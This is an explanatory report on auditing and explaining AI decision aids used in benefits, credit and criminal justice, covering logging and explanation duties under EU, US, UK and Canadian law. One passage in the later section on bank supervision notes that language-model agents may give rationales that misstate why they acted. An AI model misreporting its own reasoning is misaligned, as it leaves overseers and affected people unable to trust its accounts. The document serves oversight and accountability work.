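# Auditability and Explainability in the Assessment of Deployed AI Decision Aids

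## AI decision aids, audit trails and explanations

An AI decision aid is a system whose score, ranking or recommendation informs a decision by a person or organisation. Banks use such systems when considering loan applications, employers when sorting job candidates, hospitals when choosing treatments, and welfare offices when selecting claims to check. Often a member of staff receives the output and then approves, refuses or looks further. When someone later disputes the result, the organisation has to show what happened in that case and why. How well it can do so depends on auditability and explainability. Auditability is the degree to which someone independent can check a system and its decisions against a stated standard, using available evidence. Explainability is the degree to which people can obtain an understandable and true account of why the system produced an output.

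### Three decision aids and the people around them

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a decision aid on requests for advances, which are early payments to people who have claimed the benefit Universal Credit and are still waiting for their first instalment. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the tool is a machine learning classifier: a program that has learned from the outcomes of past requests to estimate the probability that a new one is fraudulent. It refers high-risk requests to an employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines the payment. DWP mixes a control group into these referrals. The employee receives no risk rating and does not learn that a model produced the referral, an arrangement that DWP intends as a guard against human bias. The department paid out 1.4 million advances in 2024–25. Over three years its staff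 rejected about 7,000 requests that the model had flagged, a figure that DWP's most senior official gave to MPs and that appears in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

The German credit agency SCHUFA supplies a score between 100 and 999 that banks, telephone companies and retailers use to judge whether a customer is likely to pay. The score is the sum of the points earned on twelve criteria. A history free of payment problems earns 264 points, according to PwC Legal. Banks consider the score alongside other data.

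American courts have used a third system, COMPAS, to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), keeps the formula and the weights secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult the score but warned that it should not be the sole basis of a decision.

The same parties recur in all three settings. The provider develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer uses it to make decisions. SCHUFA is a provider and the bank is a deployer. DWP, which involved no third party in its model, is both. The human reviewer, who may be a DWP employee, the bank's loan officer or the judge, considers the output before the decision takes effect. The affected person is the person the decision is about. An auditor independently checks the system or its decisions, from inside or outside the organisation. DWP's auditors include the National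 Audit Office (NAO), which examines public spending on behalf of Parliament.

It matters exactly where an output enters the process. In October 2026 DWP stated, in an answer on UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. This is consistent with the advances model, which sends requests to a decision maker rather than an investigator. It is also consistent with a newer trial, covered a month later in IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), in which a model picks existing claims for review and staff make all decisions. But a referral itself affects claimants. NAO's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* points out that people whom the advances model flags are more likely to have to find and supply extra evidence.

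### Audit, auditability, transparency and explainability

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically of whether something complies with standards fixed in advance. Auditability is a system's capacity to be evaluated in this way. This capacity is partly technical, such as logs and traceable data, and partly organisational, since someone must have written the documentation and outsiders must be able to access it. The paper uses "transparency" to mean the availability of information about a system's design, data, decision processes and context of use, while "explainability" concerns whether humans can understand those processes.

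People often confuse transparency, explainability and auditability. A lender that publishes a thousand pages of technical documentation, for example, is transparent even if hardly any customer could follow them. Its system is explainable if the lender can give the customer a true account that she understands. The system is auditable if an outsider can test the lender's statements against evidence, even if that evidence stays confidential. *Can AI be Auditable?* treats auditability as something a system can have whether or not it is transparent or explainable.

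Confidential checking is common where openness might help people to cheat. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines auditability, for AI agents that carry out long chains of actions, by what "authorised parties" can reconstruct and verify, and the definition does not mention the general public. In its public description of its advances model, DWP withholds the architecture, version and development data under freedom of information law, so a claimant who reads the description learns little about how the model reaches a score. Outside bodies can still question the department. The IMA, which monitors citizens' rights in the UK, reports in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that it took up concerns that the processing of advances discriminated against certain nationalities, sought assurance from DWP,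 and closed the matter with no further action.

Much of an auditor's evidence comes from the audit trail, the time-ordered record of a system's decisions, changes, approvals and human interventions. The part of the trail that concerns one decision is the decision record. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, add that a trail should be tamper-evident, meaning that a checker can detect later changes to it even if nothing prevented them. They illustrate the need with an invented bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. When a complaint arrives months later, investigators must find out which version of the chatbot was live, which settings were active and who had approved them. In many organisations, that information is scattered across engineers' tools, configuration files and email threads.

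### Reviewability

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) starts from a related idea in law, the way English courts review decisions by public bodies. The court generally examines the process rather than whether the outcome was right. It checks whether the official considered all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, whether she handed the decision over entirely to somebody else, and whether she appeared biased. English administrative law imposes no general duty to give reasons, yet courts have used this approach on decisions of life and death.

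Cobbe and colleagues apply the approach to automated decisions. To check whether a system relied on irrelevant information, a reviewer can look at the factors the designer selected, the training data, the data staff entered in the case and the outputs they relied on. She can mostly do this without understanding the model's inner workings. Cobbe and colleagues consider a process reviewable when the organisation keeps suitable records at every stage, from the decision to commission a system, through building and using it, to later investigation. The records have to capture what actually happens, because daily practice tends to drift from the written procedure.

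This is also an argument against relying too heavily on explanations. Problems often begin with the purpose for which someone bought the model or the habits of the staff who use it, and explaining the model's arithmetic will not reveal them. Explanations also shift work onto affected people, who must understand and challenge a system they seldom chose. But recording more is not always better. Cobbe and colleagues warn that indiscriminate logs overwhelm reviewers and create privacy risks, and they ask for information that is relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to its recipients. They draw their framework from legal practice and did not test it on a working system. It also shares a limit with that practice, since a sound process does not establish that a decision was right, which is usually what a refused borrower wants to know.

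Verma and colleagues fold reviewability into their own concept of auditability, and the word "auditability" covers both from here on.

### One property without the other

An AI decision aid can be auditable but hard to explain. A lender, for example, might score applicants with a neural network too complicated for its own engineers to explain. For every application, the lender logs the data, the model version, the score and the officer's action, and it protects the log against alteration. An auditor can then verify that the data match the applicant's documents, that someone with authority approved the model version and that the officer followed the rules. The auditor can also compare error rates between groups of applicants. But the lender can tell an applicant little about why she scored badly.

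A second lender scores applicants with a short points table that any clerk can explain, but it keeps no log. A year after a refusal, an applicant says that the clerk typed in the wrong income. Nobody can now establish what the clerk typed, whether the same table was in force that day, or whether an officer looked at the case. The decision therefore cannot be audited, even though the rule is explainable. The lender also cannot explain how it scored this applicant, because that requires the inputs as well as the rule.

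SCHUFA comes close to full explainability for its new score by providing the formula and a tool that lets people calculate the result from their own data. But the score is not the loan decision, and the lender may not have used that score. SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* reports that around 25 percent of companies had moved to it from the older industry scores, and that about half of customers were expected to use it by the end of 2026. *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) reports that journalists at two German news organisations found that SCHUFA also maintains other models, including a separate mortgage score. SCHUFA has defended itself against the charge of opacity, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026). A refused borrower can reproduce her score exactly and still need the bank's decision record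 to learn whether it played any part in the refusal.

A decision rule can be easy to understand and still discriminate. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, selected students for grant checks using three factors: type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. None of the factors was origin, but external auditors, using data and documents DUO gave them, found that the rule indirectly discriminated against students with a non-European migration background. Finding this took evidence about whom the rule had selected, because reading the rule would not have exposed it. The government apologised in 2024 and announced €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students.

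COMPAS could be partly audited even though its formula was secret. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica, an American news organisation, compared scores with what defendants later did. They found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants had received high-risk labels at about twice the rate of white defendants. This comparison checked the system's pattern of errors, but no defendant could use it to test the basis of an individual score. Auditability therefore comes in degrees, since a system may allow some kinds of check but not others.

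Explanations can still help auditors. Verma and colleagues list the opacity of complex models among the main technical barriers to auditing, and an auditor who knows what drives a score has a better idea of where to look for errors.

### What an assessor asks about a decision

Anyone who assesses a disputed decision needs to know what happened, why it happened, whether it was right and who is answerable for it. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), makes similar distinctions in its guidance *What goes into an explanation?*, which separates explanations of the data used in a decision, the reasons for it and who is responsible for it, among other types.

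The record of what happened consists of the input data, the system version that ran, the output, and what the human reviewer then did. When a person reviews the output before a decision is made, explaining the decision requires both the causes of the output and the reviewer's reasons. The ICO expects organisations to make clear how and why a person reached a judgement that draws on an AI output. In DWP's case, an account of the model's score would explain why an employee received the request, but not why she declined it, because she never saw the score.

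Whether a decision was right depends on a standard, and reasonable standards can conflict. Northpointe replied to ProPublica that COMPAS was fair because Black and white defendants with the same score went on to reoffend at broadly the same rate. Cobbe and colleagues note that this definition of fairness is mathematically incompatible with ProPublica's, so they want organisations to record which definition they chose. DWP faced a milder form of the problem. In its July 2025 fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, it found that the model referred non-UK nationals and some older age groups more often than the comparison groups, although those referrals were not correct more often. DWP decided to retrain the model and keep using it in the meantime, reasoning that a human always makes the decision and that the model finds fraud risk about three times as effectively as random selection.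 Someone who gave more weight to equal treatment could accept these findings and still object to keeping the model in use.

An explanation cannot show whether an output is right either. A faithful explanation correctly describes what drove the system's output, whether that output is good or bad. After SCHUFA introduced its new score, the German consumer federation vzbv (2026) collected complaints from people whose rating had dropped although their finances had not changed. One of them called the change neither transparent nor justified. A clearer account of the formula would address only the complaint about transparency.

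Responsibility is easy to lose among several parties. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) describes a pattern in which the provider blames the conditions of use, the deployer blames the complexity of the technology, and the staff member says she followed the recommendation. Cobbe and colleagues, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, treat accountability as a relationship in which one party owes an account to another, such as a court, a regulator or the affected person, and may face consequences. A log may show every step of a decision and still leave nobody accountable for it if it doesn't record names or roles.

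### A fictional loan refusal

Consider a bank that buys a scoring system from a software company. The company is the provider and the bank the deployer. The system takes three facts about an applicant: yearly income in thousands, the debt ratio (debt payments as a percentage of income) and the number of missed payments. It combines them as follows:

Score = 500 + 4 × income − 3 × debt ratio − 40 × missed payments

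The system recommends approval at 450 or more and refusal below that. A loan officer at the bank reviews each recommendation and may confirm or override it.

A woman applies for a loan. Her details, beside those of the bank's average applicant, are these:

| | Applicant | Average applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 30 | 40 |
| Debt ratio (percent) | 45 | 30 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 0.5 |
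| Score | 405 | 550 |

Her score is 500 + 120 − 135 − 80 = 405, which is 45 points short of the threshold. The average applicant's score is 500 + 160 − 90 − 20 = 550. The system recommends refusal, and the loan officer confirms it.

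## What the law requires organisations to record and explain

If the bank in the loan example operated in the European Union, several laws would apply to its refusal. The AI Act determines what the bank and its software supplier must log. Data protection law and consumer credit law determine most of what the bank must tell the applicant, and a newer right in the AI Act may entitle the applicant to more. A bank in the United States, Canada or the UK would face different rules, some of which date from the 1970s.

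### Logs under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex I covers AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices, and Annex III lists sensitive uses. These include scoring individuals' creditworthiness, screening job applications, deciding on public benefits, and pricing life and health insurance, according to *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry. The loan system therefore falls under Annex III.

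Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these logs must help to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, help the provider to monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer to monitor it in use. All three purposes concern the system's behaviour as a whole, and Article 12 does not mention disputes over individual decisions. It also sets no general list of fields to record, so the provider has to work out which events are relevant.

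Article 12 lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, which typically means recognising people at a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Logs of such a system must contain at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Lending systems have no equivalent requirement, so a log could satisfy Article 12 without identifying the loan officer who confirmed a refusal.

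Article 12 also does not mention tamper evidence. An organisation would not breach the article by keeping its logs in an ordinary file that staff could rewrite without trace, although the Act's separate cybersecurity requirements might prohibit this.

Articles 19 and 26 specify who must keep the logs and for how long. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, the provider must keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers. If the scoring software runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier may hold the log of the calculation while the bank holds the record of what the officer did, so an assessor would need both.

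Six months is short for a dispute about a loan. A borrower who discovers an error a year after her refusal may find that the logs have been deleted, unless the organisation decided that the system's purpose required keeping them longer. Banks that fall under EU rules on internal governance keep the logs with their other financial services documentation. According to the text of Article 26(6) reproduced by Cyberday, a compliance software company, this also applies to banks that only deploy a system. How long a bank keeps its logs therefore depends on financial law as well as on the AI Act.

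### The postponement and the draft standards

None of these three articles applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. For Annex I systems, the date is now 2 August 2028. The lawmakers explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that keeping the old date would have raised costs unjustifiably.

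Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the new start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The relevant date is when the first unit of that type and model reached the market. If the software company sells its first copy in November 2027, a second bank that buys the same unchanged product in 2029 would not have to keep logs under the Act. Public authorities and their suppliers, however, must bring even unchanged systems into compliance by 2 August 2030.

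The amendment also changed who can obtain the records. Under the new Article 77, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can request documentation through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products under the Act. That authority must get the documents from the provider or deployer where necessary. A new Article 4a allows deployers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect bias. The auditors of the Dutch student grant checks needed this kind of evidence to find the discrimination. Article 4a permits this testing but does not require it.

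European and international standards bodies are drafting the detail that Article 12 lacks. The first part of the *AI trustworthiness framework* from CEN, the European standards committee, is a draft standard on logging, prEN 18229-1. It went out for comment on 28 May 2026, and CEN forecasts publication on 30 May 2027, about six months before the logging duties begin. The draft is not yet harmonised, meaning the EU has not cited it in its Official Journal. Once the EU does so, a provider that follows the standard will be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

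The draft goes beyond the Act in some respects. It includes a clause on protecting logs and ties how long they must be kept to the kind of harm a system could cause. If the harm would be irreversible, the provider must keep logs until someone could identify the harm and attribute it. But for Article 12, the draft defines traceability as being able to reconstruct enough of the system's functioning for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An organisation could meet that definition and still be unable to show someone refused a loan what happened in their case.

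CEN's draft relies in turn on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which had reached the final draft stage by May 2026. The German technology association VDE describes an earlier version in *EU AI Act* (2025). Under that version, systems would log routine operation, automated monitoring and human interventions. Entries would include time stamps, component identifiers, details of errors and how the system handled them, and user identities where privacy permits. Rules would govern who may read, write or delete the logs. An annex offers a sample data structure, but the draft does not require a fixed format, so two compliant lenders could keep records that an auditor cannot easily compare.

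### A refused phone contract

The duty to explain is more developed than the duty to record, largely because of the courts. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds this phrase in Articles 13 and 14, which apply when an organisation collects the data, and Article 15, which lets people ask for the information later. Article 22 generally protects people from decisions made entirely by machine that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. The words "explanation of the decision reached" appear only in recital 71, part of the preamble, so it was unclear whether people could demand an explanation of their own case.

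The Court of Justice of the European Union removed much of that doubt on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet to refuse a customer a contract costing €10 a month. The customer asked how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data, and the company declined to give details, saying that its algorithm was a trade secret.

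An Austrian court found, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not giving a customer meaningful information about the logic involved, or at the very least by not adequately explaining why it could not. When the customer tried to enforce that ruling, the enforcing court did not know what the company had to disclose, so it referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). Part of the difficulty, according to A&O Shearman's *CJEU Issues Judgment On Balancing The Right Of Access* (2025), was that the result the company had communicated to the customer could differ from the result of its actual profiling. The CJEU held that the customer may ask for information about such a mismatch, and that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied.

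*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, sets out the standard. The organisation must describe the procedure and principles so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible, and A&O Shearman add that a detailed description of every step fails for the same reason. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. In the loan example, the bank could say that the applicant would have scored 450, just enough for a recommendation to approve, with a debt ratio of 30 percent instead of 45.

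The Court set these requirements so that the person can express her view and contest the decision. The judgment sets no logging rules, but the words "actually applied" mean that a lender with no record of the applicant's data or the model version will struggle to comply.

Organisations may still withhold some information to protect trade secrets, but they can no longer decide this alone. An organisation that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the affected person may see. National law may not settle that balance in advance, so the Court ruled out applying an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access wherever it would compromise a trade secret. A&O Shearman expect further questions about when and how companies should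 consult the authorities, which also take on more work. The procedure matters as much for auditability as for explanation, because it lets an independent body see a method that the affected person may never see in full.

### Scores that decide

A weakness of the GDPR right is that Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so a bank can reply that a loan officer made the decision. Wendehorst and Dorffner report that a token human was never enough to defeat the right, because the person must have the training and authority to depart from the system's proposal. But many lawyers thought Article 22 did not apply if the officer really could examine the case, even if she tended to accept the system's proposals.

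The Court narrowed this loophole in December 2023 in the SCHUFA case, C-634/21. It held that a credit agency itself makes an automated decision when it calculates the probability that someone will meet future payment commitments, if that score plays a decisive part in whether another company enters into, carries out or ends a contract with that person. The score can therefore count as the decision even if a bank employee signs the refusal. Otherwise the agency could have denied making a decision, while the bank could have said that it did not know how the score was calculated.

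SCHUFA produced scores for other organisations to use, whereas the fictional bank runs the software itself, so the ruling does not apply directly. Under its reasoning, though, it matters how far the outcome depends on the score. If the bank's officers almost always confirm the recommendation, the applicant has a good argument that their review changes nothing. To prove it, she needs records of how often officers depart from the system's recommendations. She won't have these, so the strength of her right depends partly on evidence that the bank holds.

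### Article 86 and whether it applies yet

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of an Annex III system, other than systems for critical infrastructure. It does not say that the decision must be based "solely" on that output. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

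The European Parliament added this right to an explanation in 2023; it was in neither the Commission's proposal nor the Council's position. Wendehorst and Dorffner call it the Act's only individual right in the strict sense. They argue that it must reach further than the GDPR, because otherwise it would add nothing. They think it should cover any use of a system capable of materially influencing the outcome. Recital 171 supports a narrower reading, since it refers to decisions that rest predominantly on the system's output. Some systems are exempt from high-risk status because they do not materially influence decisions. In Wendehorst and Dorffner's view, a provider can rely on this exemption for its product, but a bank that deploys a high-risk system cannot avoid giving an explanation by saying that it used the system only for minor tasks.

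It is hard to say whether Article 86 already applies. The 2026 amendment postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general start date of 2 August 2026 did not change. *Article 86*, a page in artificialintelligenceact.eu's unofficial online edition of the Act, gives the same date for this right. On this reading, people have been able to demand explanations since August.

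Article 86 took effect in August, but two other provisions suggest that it does not yet cover any system. It applies only to high-risk systems, and Article 6, which sets the rules for that classification, has been postponed. Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle. It applies "this Regulation", not merely Chapter III, to older systems only if their design changes significantly after the postponed date. Taken literally, this excludes every Annex III system in use today, since all of them reached the market before December 2027.

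A refused applicant could answer that the European Parliament and Council gave the lack of standards and authorities as their reason for the delay, and described the exemption for older systems mainly as relief for providers. A bank doesn't need a technical standard to tell a customer why it refused her. The lawmakers' reasons therefore support the applicant, although the wording of Article 111(2) supports the bank. Until a court decides, a deployer that answers requests for an explanation now runs less risk than one that waits.

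Even if the right to an explanation already applies, the duties that should support it start only in December 2027. Article 13 will require providers to give deployers information about a high-risk system. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) notes that the deployer owes the explanation but could build it from this information, and proposes that providers attach a card to each explanation setting out what it covers and its limits. Article 26(11) will require deployers to tell people that a high-risk system is in use. Until December 2027, a deployer might have to explain a system even though the Act does not yet require the provider to give it documentation, or anyone to tell the person receiving the explanation that the system exists.

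### The separate right in consumer credit

Article 86 may not matter for most loans, because under its third paragraph it applies only where no other EU law grants the same right. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that this removes credit scoring from its scope. The paper cites the recast Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. Under Article 18 of the directive, consumers whose creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data can obtain a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, which must include the logic and risks of the processing, its significance and its effects on the decision. They can also express their own view and ask for a review.

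Article 86 still seems to apply to some credit decisions, because it excludes cases only "to the extent" that another law provides the right. The directive protects consumers, whereas Annex III covers the creditworthiness of all natural persons, including a self-employed plumber who wants a loan for a van. Wendehorst and Dorffner count credit scoring among the systems that Article 86 covers and use a credit check as their main example. For the consumer in the loan example, however, the directive is the more direct route.

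For her, the three laws differ mainly in what she must establish first. Under the GDPR, she must show that the decision was solely automated, or that the score was decisive in the way the SCHUFA ruling describes. Under the directive, she need only show that automated processing formed part of the assessment, so the loan officer's involvement does not defeat her claim. Neither the GDPR nor the directive requires the software to count as AI. Article 86 would require a high-risk AI system and an effect she considers harmful.

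The laws also differ in what the explanation must contain. Suppose the officer refused the loan partly because of a note on the file about the applicant's employer. An explanation of the score under the GDPR could be complete without mentioning the note. Article 86 extends to the main elements of the decision, which should include the officer's reasons. The directive's scope is between the two because it covers the assessment of creditworthiness, and a lender might dispute whether the note was part of that assessment. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* complains that the content of the right remains unclear, and that some explanations make sense only to people who understand higher mathematics. A separate question is whether the outputs of technical explanation methods satisfy any of these laws.

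### American reasons and bank supervision

In the United States, people refused credit have had a right to know why since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has 30 days from a completed application to tell a consumer that it has refused her. It must state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. The reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, which in the loan example might be the two missed payments and the high debt ratio.

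This duty applies whether a clerk, a points table or a neural network produced the refusal, so the European argument about human involvement does not arise. It requires less explanation than European law, because the lender need not describe how it used the data or say what change would have led to approval. However, Regulation B requires lenders to keep consumer applications, the information they used to evaluate them and the stated reasons for 25 months, about four times the AI Act's minimum for logs.

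The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, published circulars in 2022 and 2023 on lenders that use complex algorithms. The bureau said that a lender cannot use its model's complexity to excuse vague reasons, and that it cannot pick the nearest item from a sample list if the item does not reflect the real reason. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025. However, circulars only interpret existing law, and the duty rests on the Act and the regulation, so withdrawing a circular does not exempt lenders from it.

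American bank supervisors examine the same systems for risk. They want to know whether a bank can trust its models, and the evidence goes to validators, internal auditors and examiners rather than to customers. For more than a decade the standard was SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter. It called for staff independent of the developers to test whether a model was conceptually sound, monitor it in use and compare its outputs with what later happened. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that SR 26-2 and a parallel bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which it describes as novel and rapidly evolving.

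The model risk guidance still covers a conventional credit score. It does not cover a language model that reads an application and drafts a recommendation, although such a system is harder to check. Ren and colleagues explain that the older controls fit such a system badly because they assume that someone has written down the logic, that the firm's own records capture the state of the system, and that a validated version behaves the same way until the firm changes it. An agent built on a language model gives reasons that may misstate why it acted, stores beliefs in its own memory, and can respond differently to identical inputs. Its vendor may also update the underlying model. Regulation B still requires lenders to give reasons, so a lender could owe a customer specific reasons for a refusal without having any model risk guidance on how to test the system behind them.

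Trading firms already keep extensive records. EU rules under the MiFID II directive require investment firms to test trading algorithms before deployment, monitor them in real time and store records of their activity. In the United States, supervisors can use order audit trails to reconstruct who ordered what and when. Ren and colleagues observe that when a language model agent places an order, the trail still shows the order but no longer the reason for it. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, holds firms fully responsible for algorithms they buy, so a firm cannot answer a supervisor by referring to its vendor.

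### Canada and the UK

Canada's bank and insurance supervisor, OSFI, has taken a broader approach than its American counterparts. Its Guideline E-23 on model risk, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, expressly covers AI and machine learning. Federally regulated institutions will have to keep an inventory of their models, rate the risk of each model and document each one throughout its life. Friesen (2026) wrote in July, in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, that banks and insurers had less than a year to prove to regulators how their AI makes decisions. As in the United States, this evidence is for the supervisor, and the guideline gives no rights to customers who are refused.

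Guidance from the UK regulator, the ICO, addresses both audiences by distinguishing process-based explanations, which show that an organisation governed its system well in design and use, from outcome-based explanations, which clarify the result in one case. It applies this distinction to each type of explanation. For data, the process-based explanation covers the sources of the training data and the checks on their quality, while the outcome-based explanation identifies which of the person's own details the system used and where they came from. An explanation of fairness covers both the steps the organisation took against bias and whether it treated the individual equitably.

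An organisation can give good process-based explanations and poor outcome-based ones, or the reverse. DWP's published fairness assessment of its advances model is process-based and contains nothing about an individual claimant's request. The ICO also wants outcome-based explanations of the reasons for a decision to show how a statistical result applies to the particular person. This is difficult because a model trained on past cases captures only how people with similar data fared. Responsibility is the only type of explanation that the ICO treats as almost entirely about process, but organisations should still tell people how to ask for a human review, whom to contact and how long it will take.

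The binding rules are in the UK GDPR. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose data protection provisions are now in force, rewrote its provisions on significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Organisations must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. For a bank that involves a loan officer in its decisions, these safeguards are less relevant than the ICO's non-binding guidance on explaining human judgements that draw on an AI output.

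### Duties, holders and dates

| Duty | Who owes it | Evidence or explanation required | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Provider of a high-risk system | Capacity to log relevant events automatically; four minimum fields for remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Provider and deployer, each for logs under its control | Logs for at least six months unless other law differs; banks keep them with financial services documentation | Same as Article 12 |
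| prEN 18229-1 (draft standard) | Voluntary for providers | Choice of events to log, retention and log protection | Publication forecast for 30 May 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 15, with the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings | Organisation that controls the automated decision | Procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | In force; rulings of December 2023 and February 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer of most Annex III systems | Role of the system and main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 on paper; doubtful in practice before 2 December 2027 |
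| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Lender | Logic, risks, significance and effects of automated processing in the credit assessment | 20 November 2026 |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Lender | Specific principal reasons for refusal; consumer credit records for 25 months | In force |
| SR 26-2 (US guidance) | Banks | Model risk management, with generative and agentic AI out of scope | April 2026 |
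| Guideline E-23 (Canada) | Federally regulated financial institutions | Model inventory, risk ratings and documentation | 1 May 2027 |
| ICO guidance (UK) | Organisations that use AI in decisions about people | Process-based and outcome-based explanations | Current guidance |

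## What a decision record must contain

Most of the laws described above require organisations to log or explain decisions but don't list what the record of a single decision must contain. Ren and colleagues propose testing whether a reviewer can reconstruct the decision from the records alone. To pass this test, an organisation has to record the system's inputs, version and output, what a person did with the output, and who had approved this use of the system.

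### From the inputs to the officer's action

For each input, the record needs the value, its source and the time. A reviewer can redo the calculation from the value, but needs the source to check whether the value was right. An income of 30 might come from a payslip, the applicant's own statement or a clerk's typing error. The time matters because sources change. A credit agency may correct its file in May, after the bank has used the April version. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a standard format for decision records that, for this reason, stores the version of each source.

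The record must also identify the exact model version and its configuration, because a change to either can change the recommendation for the same inputs. In the loan example, the configuration includes the approval threshold. If the bank had raised the threshold from 400 to 450 the week before, the applicant's score of 405 would have led to a recommendation to approve under the old setting. A reviewer who knew only the product's name would miss the change.

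Language models need a longer record because their output also depends on the prompt (the instructions and case details they receive), on settings that control how varied the answers are, and on any documents the software retrieves. Ojewale and colleagues want organisations to number each version of their prompts, document indexes and safety rules, and to log who changed them and when. Without these records, a reviewer could check the application and the model version and still miss that the software had retrieved an outdated lending policy.

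A decision record can document the context of a neural network's output, such as the inputs, the model's confidence and the limits the organisation set on its operation, but even a full record cannot include the network's reasoning. Solozobov points out that such a model produces no list of the rules it applied or the alternatives it considered. A language model can write a rationale, but Ren and colleagues treat this as a claim to test against other records.

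The output should include the score as well as the recommendation. An applicant who scores 449 and one who scores 200 both receive a recommendation to refuse, but an officer has more reason to look closely at the applicant who scored 449.

The record must also state what the reviewer did and why. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) gives a sample record from a system that labels the causes of equipment faults. The system first gave a faulty sensor a higher value (0.907) than a faulty linkage (0.839). A reviewer rejected one argument for the sensor because the evidence excluded that unit's serial number, and added the argument that replacing the sensor had not fixed the fault. The sensor's value fell to −1.016, and she authorised the linkage label. The record numbers each action and includes the reviewer's identity and reason, so an outsider can see what she changed and why.

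It is easy to forget to record when someone accepts an algorithm's output. Solozobov's format requires a name and a reason when someone overrides the output, but not when they accept it. The record of a loan refusal could therefore pass the format's checks without naming the officer who confirmed it. The bank can avoid this by logging the confirmation as a separate human decision, linked to the score, because the format always requires a name and a reason for human decisions. Recording the confirmation matters for the applicant's rights because the SCHUFA ruling makes it important whether the officer's review was more than a formality.

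The officer should also record her reason at the time she decides. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) takes this principle from American administrative law, under which courts judge an agency on the grounds it gave when it acted and are suspicious of reasons it supplies afterwards. A reason written after a complaint may be accurate, but a reader cannot tell it from a rationalisation.

### Approvals and changes before the decision

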